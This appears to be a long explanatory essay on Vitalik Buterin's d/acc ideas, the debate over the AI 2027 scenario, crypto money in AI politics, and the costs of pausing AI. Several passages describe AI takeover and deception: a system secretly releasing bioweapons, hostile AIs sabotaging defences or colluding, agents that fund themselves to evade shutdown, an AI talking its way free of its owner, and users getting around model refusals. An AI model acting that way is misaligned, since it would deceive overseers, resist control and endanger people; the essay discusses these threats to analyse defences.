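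Others would accept central control to get defence. Buterin's extreme example is a thought experiment in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. Several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, and he thinks this may have caused Covid, though the pandemic's origin remains disputed. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. These criticisms are fair, but the same organization led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Central bodies can do a lot of good, and when they make a mistake, everyone who depends on them makes it too.

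The remaining group wants to slow technology down in general. Buterin replies that growth has done too much good for people to delay it lightly, and that whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will get ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, citing European food standards and the so far successful limits on nuclear proliferation, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

This is close to Verdon's selection argument, and it is a problem for Buterin too. In July 2025 Buterin wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30. He can hold both views if slowing one dangerous technology is very different from slowing all of them. But the reward for cheating is presumably largest for the most powerful technology, so his own reasoning implies that restraint will be hardest to maintain for superintelligence. That is why he wants limits that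 outsiders can check, including the soft pause.

### A suit for the mind

Within AI, Buterin prefers tools that extend a person to agents that act alone. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots in Japanese comics that a human pilot steers from inside. Drawing software gives an everyday example. A user can type a request and receive a finished picture, or she can pass drafts back and forth with the AI and make decisions at every stage. A system that keeps coming back to its user for direction is unlikely to cause a catastrophe she doesn't want. (He favours legal liability for users partly because it would push customers towards such systems.)

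Buterin doesn't think people could give orders to a superintelligence indefinitely. In *My techno-optimism*, he asks whether you, as the legal slave of an eight-year-old, could get the child to sign a paper that sets you free if you had enough time to talk. His instinctive answer is a strong yes. He therefore wants people and machines to grow closer as the machines improve, first through virtual reality and devices that read muscle signals, then through brain–computer interfaces, until the superintelligence is partly human.

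Competition works against this plan. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approving an hour's work takes more than eight hours, so a company that lets the agent run alone finishes first. Buterin concedes that civilizations where humans play a lesser role would outperform those where they insist on control. Brain–computer interfaces could pass messages faster, but the user would still have to understand what she was approving. If she gives up and approves everything, she is no longer in control. AI that strengthens its user would also strengthen a murderer, so even if the plan prevents loss of control, society still needs protection against misuse.

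Buterin has repeatedly asked what AI development is for. In February 2026 he objected to the idea that people should simply "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what humans can). HODL FM quotes him as favouring "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". The goal of building AGI specifies roughly how capable the machine should be, but not who will control it. That May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed the risks of relying too much on AI, and "sanctuary technology" that makes people safer without taking away their freedom.

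### Can anyone keep defence ahead of attack?

Many defensive tools are also useful to attackers. A report that helps a developer fix a software vulnerability can also help an attacker exploit it. A good enough missile shield lets its owner strike first without fearing retaliation. A scam filter can hide a dissident's posts if someone changes its blocklist. Buterin accepts that some technologies serve both defence and attack, and compares "defence" with "freedom", a word people use sensibly even though they disagree about hard cases. This is reasonable as long as d/acc concentrates on easy cases such as air filters, which can do little harm, but bug-finding software is much harder to classify.

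AI may also favour attack overall. When 80,000 Hours raised this sort of worry, Buterin said that attackers' advantage in one field need not be decisive, because other fields can compensate. He doubts that warfare as a whole clearly favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago, even though cannons made castles useless. But a well-defended field compensates only if attackers have to pass through it. Secure computers don't protect someone who breathes in an engineered virus, and attackers can choose the field where defence is worst.

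Suppose AI halves the total cost of a raid in the hills. Each town then needs 38 coins' worth of walls instead of 18, and the warlord's offer of 20 looks good again, assuming his own costs haven't changed. If AI also halves the price of walls, the town pays 19 coins, only one more than before. So AI could make attacks much cheaper without ruining the defenders, but only if they adopt it about as quickly as the attackers do.

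Buterin's environmental examples are less reassuring on this point. People repaired the damage from smog and to the ozone layer over decades, after it had happened. Nobody would be left to make repairs after a disaster that kills everyone, so defences have to be ready beforehand, when they look like an expensive response to something that has never happened.

Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay most compelling, and it came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building all these defences first would be a fine plan if strong AI were 50 years away. But AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later, so they argued that the world also has to slow the dangerous technology down. Refitting the ventilation of every school and office, for example, takes much longer than sending out a software update, which developers can do in a day.

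Buterin largely conceded the point in *d/acc*, which admits that his earlier essay had offered only vague appeals against risky superintelligence and goes on to discuss liability and a soft pause. He considers both to be stopgaps, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. He wants to use the time gained from a pause to build defences. This makes d/acc more convincing, but it also means that if timelines are short, building alone won't be enough and someone will have to impose a limit.

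### The quarrel over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In its worse ending, an AI system named Consensus-1 secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons in 2030, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

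In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin says he thinks the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are now, even though its own timeline includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

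He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5. These multiply to 18. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, and says this would be enough to stop even measles. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or at worst hold steady, but the disease would still spread after a 10-fold reduction, with each person infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others. His claim therefore holds only in the upper part of his range, or with some help from existing vaccines. Multiplying also assumes that each measure works equally well on the infections the others don't prevent. This may be too optimistic, since a patient who stays home could infect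 her family in rooms with no filter.

The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a powerful AI that is already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part. Buterin concedes that his biological measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). His argument also depends on Consensus-1 not controlling all the local security forces, not being able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not persuading people that they have nothing to defend against. To resist persuasion, he wants each person's own device to run an AI that is loyal to them and can warn them when a cleverer system is manipulating them.

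Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asked where this loyal AI would come from. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company believes it has. Its rivals have merged with it, gone out of business or built untrustworthy systems, so the second-strongest AI would not try to protect people either. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski added that the systems people needed protection from would be the ones building the defences, and could build them badly. Kokotajlo thought a hostile AI could publicly fund defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would never agree this was suspicious.

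Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company's staff could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts included, the staff would have a reason to suspect the AI. He also thought a friendly AI six months behind the leader might still be useful, because robot armies and air filters take years to build. Lukas Finnveden worried that several hostile AIs would cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to humans in return for a share.

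Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for many years, raised a simpler doubt in the same discussion. Some people have become delusional after long conversations with chatbots. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps up with harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk these people out of their delusions. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* shows that many defences are possible, but Yudkowsky's example is a reminder that people often don't build them.

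The main disagreement is over whether a trustworthy AI would be among the most capable systems. If one is, Buterin's filters and sensors could make a takeover slow and risky. If everyone depends on a single hostile system, these defenses probably won't work, because that system will have designed them. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, although he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months. He also shares Buterin's fear of building one dominant AI and hoping it is good.

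But keeping several developers evenly matched is hard, as Buterin saw with Ethereum. More than 70% of its network once relied on one program, Prysm, so a bug in it could have disrupted the whole network. By 2023 Prysm's share had fallen below 45%, but only because people campaigned for the alternatives. That year he worried that a self-improving AI could pull ahead before anyone had time for such a campaign.

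Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much to rely on policing. Buterin wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves", since a hostile AI could seize a central surveillance system and use it against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is practical, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can go through life in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful systems must themselves be trustworthy. Buterin can accept much of this, since he supports AI safety research and rules that make AI companies more open, but he doesn't want survival to depend on that research succeeding.

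### Early evidence from software

People can test Buterin's optimism soonest in cybersecurity, because AI already writes and checks code. He admits he is more hopeful than most experts. If only attackers had a bug-finding AI, it would do great damage at first. If everyone has one, he expects developers to run it on each new version and fix what it finds before release, eventually leaving attackers little to find. He makes an exception for software where security doesn't matter much, since companies will use AI there to write more code instead of better code.

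*Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan*, a news item from the crypto exchange BingX, describes a 2026 experiment in which AI took only weeks to draft a working version of the plans up to 2030 for Ethereum, Buterin's own network. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it.) Buterin warned that the result had massive caveats, and urged developers to put the gains into testing, formal verification and multiple implementations. The experiment shows that AI can produce code very quickly, which helps defenders only if they follow his advice. It gives little evidence of whether they will, or of how fast attackers are improving.

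Multiple implementations are separate programs that follow the same rules, so a flaw in one needn't stop the network. If three programs each have an independent 1% chance of containing a particular flaw, the chance that all three contain it is one in a million. If the same AI writes all three, it may make the same mistake each time, and that chance could be close to one in a hundred. Demski argues that AI companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so using AI from different companies might not help much.

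Old equipment is a larger problem. Buterin assumes that a developer is looking for bugs and sending out fixes. A water company whose pumps run on 15-year-old software may have no such developer, in which case better bug-finding tools help only attackers. For cases like this, he suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

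## Where crypto's builders, investors and donors stand

People with fortunes in crypto have funded Buterin's defences and campaigns both for and against limits on AI. In 2021 Buterin donated tokens that raised about $500 million for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce risks to humanity's survival. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm is one of the main funders of crypto's election spending, have since given $50 million to a network that opposes stricter AI laws.

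Donations and public statements come from a small, wealthy and outspoken part of the crypto world. They show that some of crypto's leading figures disagree about AI, but they don't show how many ordinary holders or developers take each side.

### Builders who want AI without an owner

The best-known founders of decentralized-AI projects tend to worry most about concentration of power. Illia Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. He later co-founded the blockchain NEAR and now promotes "user-owned AI", meaning systems controlled by the people who use them instead of the company that runs them. Erik Voorhees, a libertarian who founded the crypto exchange ShapeShift, launched the chat service Venice in 2024. Venice runs open models and promises not to keep conversations on its own servers, which would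 leave it with no record to sell or give to the police.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, expects machines to become far more intelligent than people and largely welcomes the prospect. He founded SingularityNET, a blockchain marketplace where developers can offer AI programs without going through a large company. He thinks a superintelligence is more likely to treat people well if many people help build it than if one company or army does. He opposed FLI's call, in an open letter of March 2023, for laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

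These projects protect users from whoever runs the AI, which is the danger their founders stress. They do much less about misuse, because a service that keeps no records protects a poisoner as much as a dissident. Users also have to trust either the promise of privacy or a chipmaker's attestation of what the server runs.

Loss of control is a harder issue still for these builders, because an AI agent that passes the walkaway test, and so keeps running after its developers disappear, is close to what people who fear loss of control have in mind. Shaw Walters created ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that can hold and spend cryptocurrency. An agent given $10,000 in coins and allowed to rent its own computers for $20 a day could run for 500 days with no further help, or indefinitely if it earned $20 a day. A cloud company can cut off an agent that causes harm, but an agent that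 pays dozens of small providers in several countries would be much harder to stop.

A founder might reply that large companies will build the same agents anyway, and that outsiders can at least inspect the open ones. Inspection can help people find problems early, but it doesn't help them turn the agent off once they have found one.

Other crypto money has gone to people whose main concern is losing control of AI. In 2021 Buterin gave about $4 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up AI development, but it later turned to studying how to keep advanced AI from harming people. Buterin's much larger gift to FLI was almost accidental.

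### A billion dollars from a dog coin

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly because of a joke and the hope that others will buy it too. Its creators wanted it to become the next Dogecoin, an older coin with a dog mascot. In 2021 they sent half of the supply to Buterin without asking him. Malwa (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* that they planned to advertise that "Vitalik owns half our supply". The price rose sharply, and Buterin's tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper.

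Buterin expected the bubble to burst and wanted to sell quickly, but first he had to get access to the tokens. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read him a 78-digit number kept in his closet. He then added it to another 78-digit number on a paper in his backpack. The sum was presumably his private key, since the largest possible Ethereum key has 78 digits. Splitting a key like this is a simple way to protect it. If the key were 7,342, he could write 5,118 on one paper and 2,224 on the other. He would need both papers to sign a transaction, and a burglar who found only one would learn almost nothing about the key.

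Buterin exchanged what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell, a charity that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people. He then gave half of the remaining SHIB to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis, when the country had more than 380,000 confirmed cases a day. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, valued that gift, including some other meme coins, at about $1.2 billion and thought it might exceed any foreign government's aid. CryptoRelief spent part of the proceeds on medical infrastructure in India and part on Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative.

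The other half went to FLI. Buterin thought the institute would be able to turn it into only $10–25 million, because SHIB had few serious buyers. This was a reasonable guess. Automated exchanges on Ethereum hold a pool of two tokens, and many of them set prices so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay constant. Each token someone sells into the pool therefore fetches less than the one before. If a pool holds ether worth E dollars and SHIB worth S dollars at the starting price, someone who sells SHIB worth s dollars (ignoring fees) receives:

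payout = E × s / (S + s)

Suppose E and S are both $20 million and the seller has SHIB worth $500 million on paper. If he sells it all at once, he gets 20 × 500 / 520, or about $19 million, which is less than 4% of the paper value. If he instead sells $10 million worth at a time and waits for new buyers to restore the pool after each sale, he gets about $6.7 million per sale, or about $333 million from 50 sales. So the value of a large meme coin holding depends on how many buyers keep arriving.

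Because SHIB kept attracting buyers, FLI raised about $500 million from its half of the tokens, 20 to 50 times what Buterin had expected. CryptoRelief raised about as much from the other half.

### Why Buterin distanced himself from FLI

FLI had shown Buterin a plan that covered all the major risks to humanity's survival, including biology, nuclear weapons and AI. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him as saying it also included work for peace and "pro-epistemics" initiatives, which he said meant helping people know the truth when others try to deceive them. The plan sounds a lot like the d/acc programme he set out two years later.

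The institute then changed its main method to cultural and political campaigning. By Buterin's account, it gave two reasons: AGI was approaching fast, and someone had to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. Buterin raised his concerns with FLI several times in private. On 13 March 2026 he made them public in a long post on X. (FLI did not immediately answer Malwa's request for comment.)

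He worried that large, well-funded political campaigns can end up solving problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it. His example was FLI's work on biological weapons, which he said mainly tries to put guardrails into AI models and machines that make DNA, so that they refuse dangerous requests.

An example shows why Buterin thinks guardrails could lead to authoritarianism. Suppose a company trains an AI to refuse questions about making viruses more contagious. Some users will get around the refusal with a cleverly worded request. If the company lets people download the model, they can also fine-tune it, training it on new examples until it stops refusing. A government that relies on refusals therefore has a reason to ban downloads. It also has a reason to keep other companies from catching up, because one of them could release a model that never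 refuses anything. Buterin fears that people will eventually support "one good-guy AI company" in establishing global dominance. He added that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

Each step makes the next more tempting, but a government can stop at any of them. The pressure to continue is strong only if guardrails are the main defence, and Buterin himself objects to relying entirely on them. The argument also works less well for DNA synthesis machines than for AI models. A machine that blocks known dangerous sequences will block them whichever AI designed them, and nobody has to ban open models for it to work. An expert might get around the block, but it would still stop some people, much as Buterin's air filters would stop some infections.

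Buterin also needs politics more than his post suggests. He has proposed a soft pause on the world's AI computing, which would require laws in several countries. Chip companies and AI laboratories would surely lobby against those laws, so someone would have to campaign for them, probably with a lot of money. He could answer that a campaign's aims matter, and that a limit on everyone is less dangerous than a rule that favours approved companies. That would fit the rest of his thinking, but it is an objection to certain laws, not to political campaigns as such.

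He did praise FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power, and its support for a "pro-human AI declaration" that calls for keeping humans in charge. He liked that the declaration appealed to conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and to people in America, Europe and China.

CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin has recently committed about $40 million to research on secure hardware and on systems that improve privacy and cybersecurity. This fits d/acc well, since better chips could protect people without a government deciding who is trustworthy. However, FLI raised more than twelve times as much from his SHIB, so his largest contribution to the politics of AI so far has probably been to a strategy he now doubts.

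### Fairshake and Leading the Future

FLI was right that AI companies and their investors would spend heavily on politics. Much of that money has moved through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Crypto companies had already shown how to use them. CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* lists the chief backers of the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, as the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 crypto money helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers and defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had often criticized the industry. Congress later passed a law that promotes stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar.

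Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the group's finances, describes it as explicitly modelled on Fairshake. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

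The two networks also share people and money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) names Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake spokesman, as one of Leading the Future's two leaders. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $50 million in four equal gifts, two in August 2025 and two in February 2026. But Leading the Future isn't a crypto industry project. NOTUS (2026) lists its other main donors in 2025 as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity, and the list includes neither Coinbase nor Ripple.

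The AI network's total funding is unclear. By its own count, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, including money for its nonprofits. Citation Needed finds only $80.8 million in donations to its super PACs over the whole election cycle. Outsiders can't check how much of the difference went to the nonprofits.

Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, which supports stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's arm, Public First Action. The table below takes all three networks' spending and the two AI networks' results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Fairshake's results from CNA's early count.

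| Network | Aim | Spending on the 2026 elections | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Laws friendly to crypto | $166 million | Won 29 of 34 races, with several undecided |
| Leading the Future | One light federal AI law | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Stricter AI oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |

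(Citation Needed's total for Leading the Future is lower, at $37.3 million.)

Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED. Its overall win rate was higher than Public First's, at 85% against 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. The most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million there on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost to a Democrat.

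The network's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in the state. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. One race can't show that the spending against him caused his loss, especially since his supporters spent almost twice as much.

The attack on Bores also backfired. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed early on that becoming the group's first target had boosted Bores's campaign. His defeat then mobilized supporters of AI safety. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and in October Conway said he would not donate again. This is some evidence for Buterin's claim that big political campaigns provoke backlashes, although here the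 money backed the side that opposes regulation.

Weigel thought AI would be harder to defend than crypto. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so most voters had little reason to care what Fairshake wanted. Far more have opinions about AI, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good. Heavy campaign spending did not always work even for crypto. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending in Ohio at $56.5 million, about a third of its total. Brown ran for the Senate there again, and this time he won.

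Supporting a winner doesn't guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future's super PAC spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the super PAC's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But the network may not need many loyal allies, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually stop most bills by refusing to let them proceed.

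### What interests can explain

Andreessen Horowitz would probably gain from light rules in both crypto and AI. Scripps News describes its founders as among the largest investors in AI companies, and strict state laws could raise those companies' costs or delay their products. Andreessen may sincerely believe his manifesto, but many people hold similar beliefs without spending $50 million on them. His investments help explain why he and Horowitz spent that much, and why the money went towards stopping state laws.

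Financial interests do less to explain which side people choose. Brockman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, both lead companies that sell very powerful AI models, yet they funded opposing networks. Buterin and Andreessen both have a lot of money in crypto but disagree about whether anyone should be able to slow AI down. Ripple helps fund Fairshake, while a super PAC belonging to Ripple's co-founder Chris Larsen supported Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law and won a seat in Congress. Public First also supported Rutinel. Larsen's group may have had other reasons to support him, so this is weak evidence of Larsen's own view of AI, but it is a reason to doubt that crypto has a single position.

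The builders of decentralized AI have interests too. Voorhees and Polosukhin are likely to have more customers if more people distrust OpenAI and Google. Buterin's wealth depends largely on Ethereum, whose users would benefit from secure hardware. Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small rival can't, so stricter rules might protect its lead. An advocate of e/acc would call that regulatory capture, but the term fits at least as well when investors pay to elect the people who will write the rules for their own companies.

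A better test of motive is whether someone keeps to a principle when it becomes inconvenient. Fifty states with different AI laws would be the kind of experiment that effective accelerationists say societies learn from. But Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen, wants to replace the states' stricter rules with a single federal set. A respectable argument for this is that a company can't easily train a different model for every state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for the whole country. One light federal law could leave developers more freedom to experiment. But if Congress passed a strict law and Texas wanted a looser one, the same investors would probably argue for letting states decide.

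## What slowing AI would cost and what it would buy

Andreessen's warning that slowing AI would lead to deaths should carry some weight even with Buterin, who objects to delays in approving medicines. But a delay could also save lives if people used the time to prepare for dangerous AI. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether it would save more lives than it loses, and on whether anyone can slow AI down without letting someone worse take the lead.

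### Four years or four hundred

Buterin and Verdon discussed whether to slow AI in their debate of 25 March 2026, joined by Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, the creator of ElizaOS. Going by the chapter times a16z crypto published with the episode, they spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization, and only about eight on "Should AI be slowed down?"

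Verdon and Buterin spent another 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, the topics on which they have the most in common. Verdon's open models and Buterin's loyal personal AI both need hardware that people can trust, because a loyal program is little use on a chip with a hidden back door.

Later they discussed crypto as a "trust layer between humans and AI". Buterin had described something similar in February. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that he wants AI agents to pay one another, post security deposits and settle disputes on Ethereum, with no company in the middle. A deposit can keep an agent honest on small jobs, because the agent loses the money if it cheats. But it would hardly deter an agent that stood to gain far more by cheating, so deposits do little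 to prevent loss of control.

According to Coinlive, Buterin said he doesn't oppose AGI but thinks reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He called a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable.

A rough calculation shows why someone might hold both views. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-year delay would lead to 24 million deaths, equal to 0.3% of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.3 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would only have to believe that four more years of preparation could remove about a thirtieth of it. A 400-year delay would lead to 2.4 billion deaths, so it would have to lower the chance by 30 points, which is more than most people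 think the total risk is.

If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold for a four-year delay rises to 1.5 points. Four hundred years would then cost 12 billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and no reduction in the risk could justify it. (Counting future generations as well would make longer delays easier to defend, because extinction would prevent those people from ever living.)

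The calculation only works if a delay lowers the risk, which Verdon denies in his selection argument. Lazzarin also opposes a pause, and has recorded an episode with Theo Jaffee called *The Case Against an AI Pause*. If they are right that a delay would make a bad outcome more likely, even a short delay isn't worthwhile.

Buterin was unsure whether humanity can really choose the eight-year path. He also complained of an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" in America, where some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless. A delay would do little harm to people who would get little from faster AI. But slowing AI wouldn't house anyone either, so his complaint is really an argument for sharing the benefits better.

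### If only some countries stop

The most obvious danger of slowing AI development is that others won't. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that this should worry even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe. He expects that if the United States paused alone, chips, money and researchers would gradually gather in other countries, where AI development would resume. The new industry would be harder for democracies to influence, and its leaders would have learned to avoid places that might pause them.

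An international treaty could prevent this, but Leicht thinks a single country that refused to sign could become a haven for AI developers. He doubts that America has enough goodwill among its allies, or enough leverage over China, to get a treaty quickly. He also expects American politicians to pass a domestic ban first, because they will want a victory to campaign on before the next presidential primaries.

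Leicht partly answers this in the same essay by saying that liberal democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI, so a country that wanted to become a haven would have trouble getting chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centers that relies on export controls for this reason. Leicht replies that supply chains can move over time, and that developers could collect the chips already abroad. Both take years, so a ban on exports might hold for a two-year pause and fail during a twenty-year one. This is another reason to think that short delays are much less harmful than long ones.

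Leicht also thinks AI has so far developed under unusually good conditions. Several private companies share the lead, and they need data centers so large that governments can easily find them. He fears that a pause would crash the AI market, and that the next industry might be secretive, run by governments, or less dependent on big data centers.

People who want a pause see less reason to protect competition among AI companies or a democratic country's lead. They argue that having several leading companies gives each a reason to hurry, and that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes little difference whether the people who lose control of it live in a democracy. Much of the dispute is about whether AI can be controlled. Someone who thinks AI will do what its makers want cares a great deal about who the makers are, and will see a unilateral pause as giving up a lead for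 nothing.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an effective global pause unlikely but warns that the institutions needed to impose one would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. This is close to Verdon's capture argument, although it comes from a forum where many people take the dangers of AI seriously.

These objections make it hard to design a good pause. The obvious way to stop developers from escaping to a haven is to give inspectors more power in more countries, but that adds to the danger of tyranny. A limit that covered only a few thousand very large sites would need only a few inspectors, so it would help with both problems for as long as dangerous AI needs such sites.

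### Who keeps the lead

A slowdown can also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Suppose one company has a million AI chips and a rival has 100,000 but is expanding quickly. If a government forbids new data centers, the rival stays at a tenth of the leader's size. If the government instead caps everyone at a million chips, the leader has to stop expanding and the rival can catch up. Both rules slow the largest projects, but someone who fears concentration of power should much prefer the cap.

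Buterin draws a similar distinction, wanting to slow huge data centers without holding back smaller or decentralized ones. Many bans on building data centers don't distinguish between them, because a town that dislikes noise and high electricity prices has no reason to care whether the owner is Microsoft or a newcomer.

A shortage of new data centers should also raise the value of existing computers, including the spare machines that some crypto networks rent out. Investors don't seem to expect this. In November 2026, Frances found that seven of the largest AI-related tokens had fallen by an average of 29.7% in 30 days, compared with 10.7% for Bitcoin. He links the fall mainly to stock investors' doubts about AI spending, and lists local bans as a new worry for the tokens of networks that sell computing power.

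### A backlog of unused chips

A pause might also make AI progress more sudden once it ends, because it could create a compute overhang, in which developers have much more compute available than their best models have used. Leicht thinks there is little or no overhang today. New techniques have tended to arrive when the hardware could barely support them, so companies have had to build more data centers before each large step, which has given everyone else some time to notice problems with the previous one.

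Suppose companies triple their compute every year, and better algorithms also triple what each chip can achieve. The effective compute behind the best models then grows ninefold each year. Now suppose a government bans all large training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the ban ends, developers can go straight to a model with 81 times the effective compute of the last one. Without the ban, people would have had a year with an intermediate model, and might have learned from it what risks the next one would pose.

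Under a ban on *building* data centers, by contrast, developers would keep training models on the chips they have, using better algorithms as they arrive. When the ban ended, they would have to build data centers and connect them to electricity before they could use more chips, so progress would speed up again over years instead of overnight.

Buterin's emergency switch would leave a backlog of chips ready to be turned back on, which counts against the switch and in favour of slowing construction. Some supporters of a pause think the backlog matters little. They expect a far bigger jump when AI systems can improve AI without human help, and would accept some backlog to prepare for that.

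### What people could do with the time

Extra time is most useful for work that better AI won't speed up much. Buterin said in the March debate that computing power alone can't accelerate paths that take people's involvement and circumstances seriously. For example, if a country has a million public buildings to refit with air filters and enough workers to refit 100,000 a year, it will have protected 40% of them if AGI arrives in four years and 80% if it arrives in eight.

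Institutions also move at a human pace. If AGI arrived four years after the debate, American voters would have one presidential election and two congressional elections in which to react to what they had seen of AI. Eight years would double both numbers. With the extra time, courts could finish deciding who pays when an AI system does damage, and other countries could copy the laws that worked. Governments might still make bad decisions, or fail to agree on any.

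The benefit of slowing AI is less clear for cybersecurity, because defenders use AI too. If AI improved half as fast, so would the tools that find bugs for developers to fix. But people still have to install the fixes, and a slowdown would give them more time. A water company that replaces its control equipment every 15 years would replace about a quarter of it in four years and half in eight, however good its bug-finding software is.

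Slower progress could also reduce the advantage of being slightly ahead. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate keeps rising, a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two companies follow the same path half a year apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as its rival. If capability is instead proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of years left before some date when growth explodes, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as its rival when it has five years left, 1.5 times with one year left, and six times with about five weeks left.

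In Buterin's worst case, someone makes one discovery that multiplies available compute by 100 and uses it to find all the other possible improvements before anyone else can.

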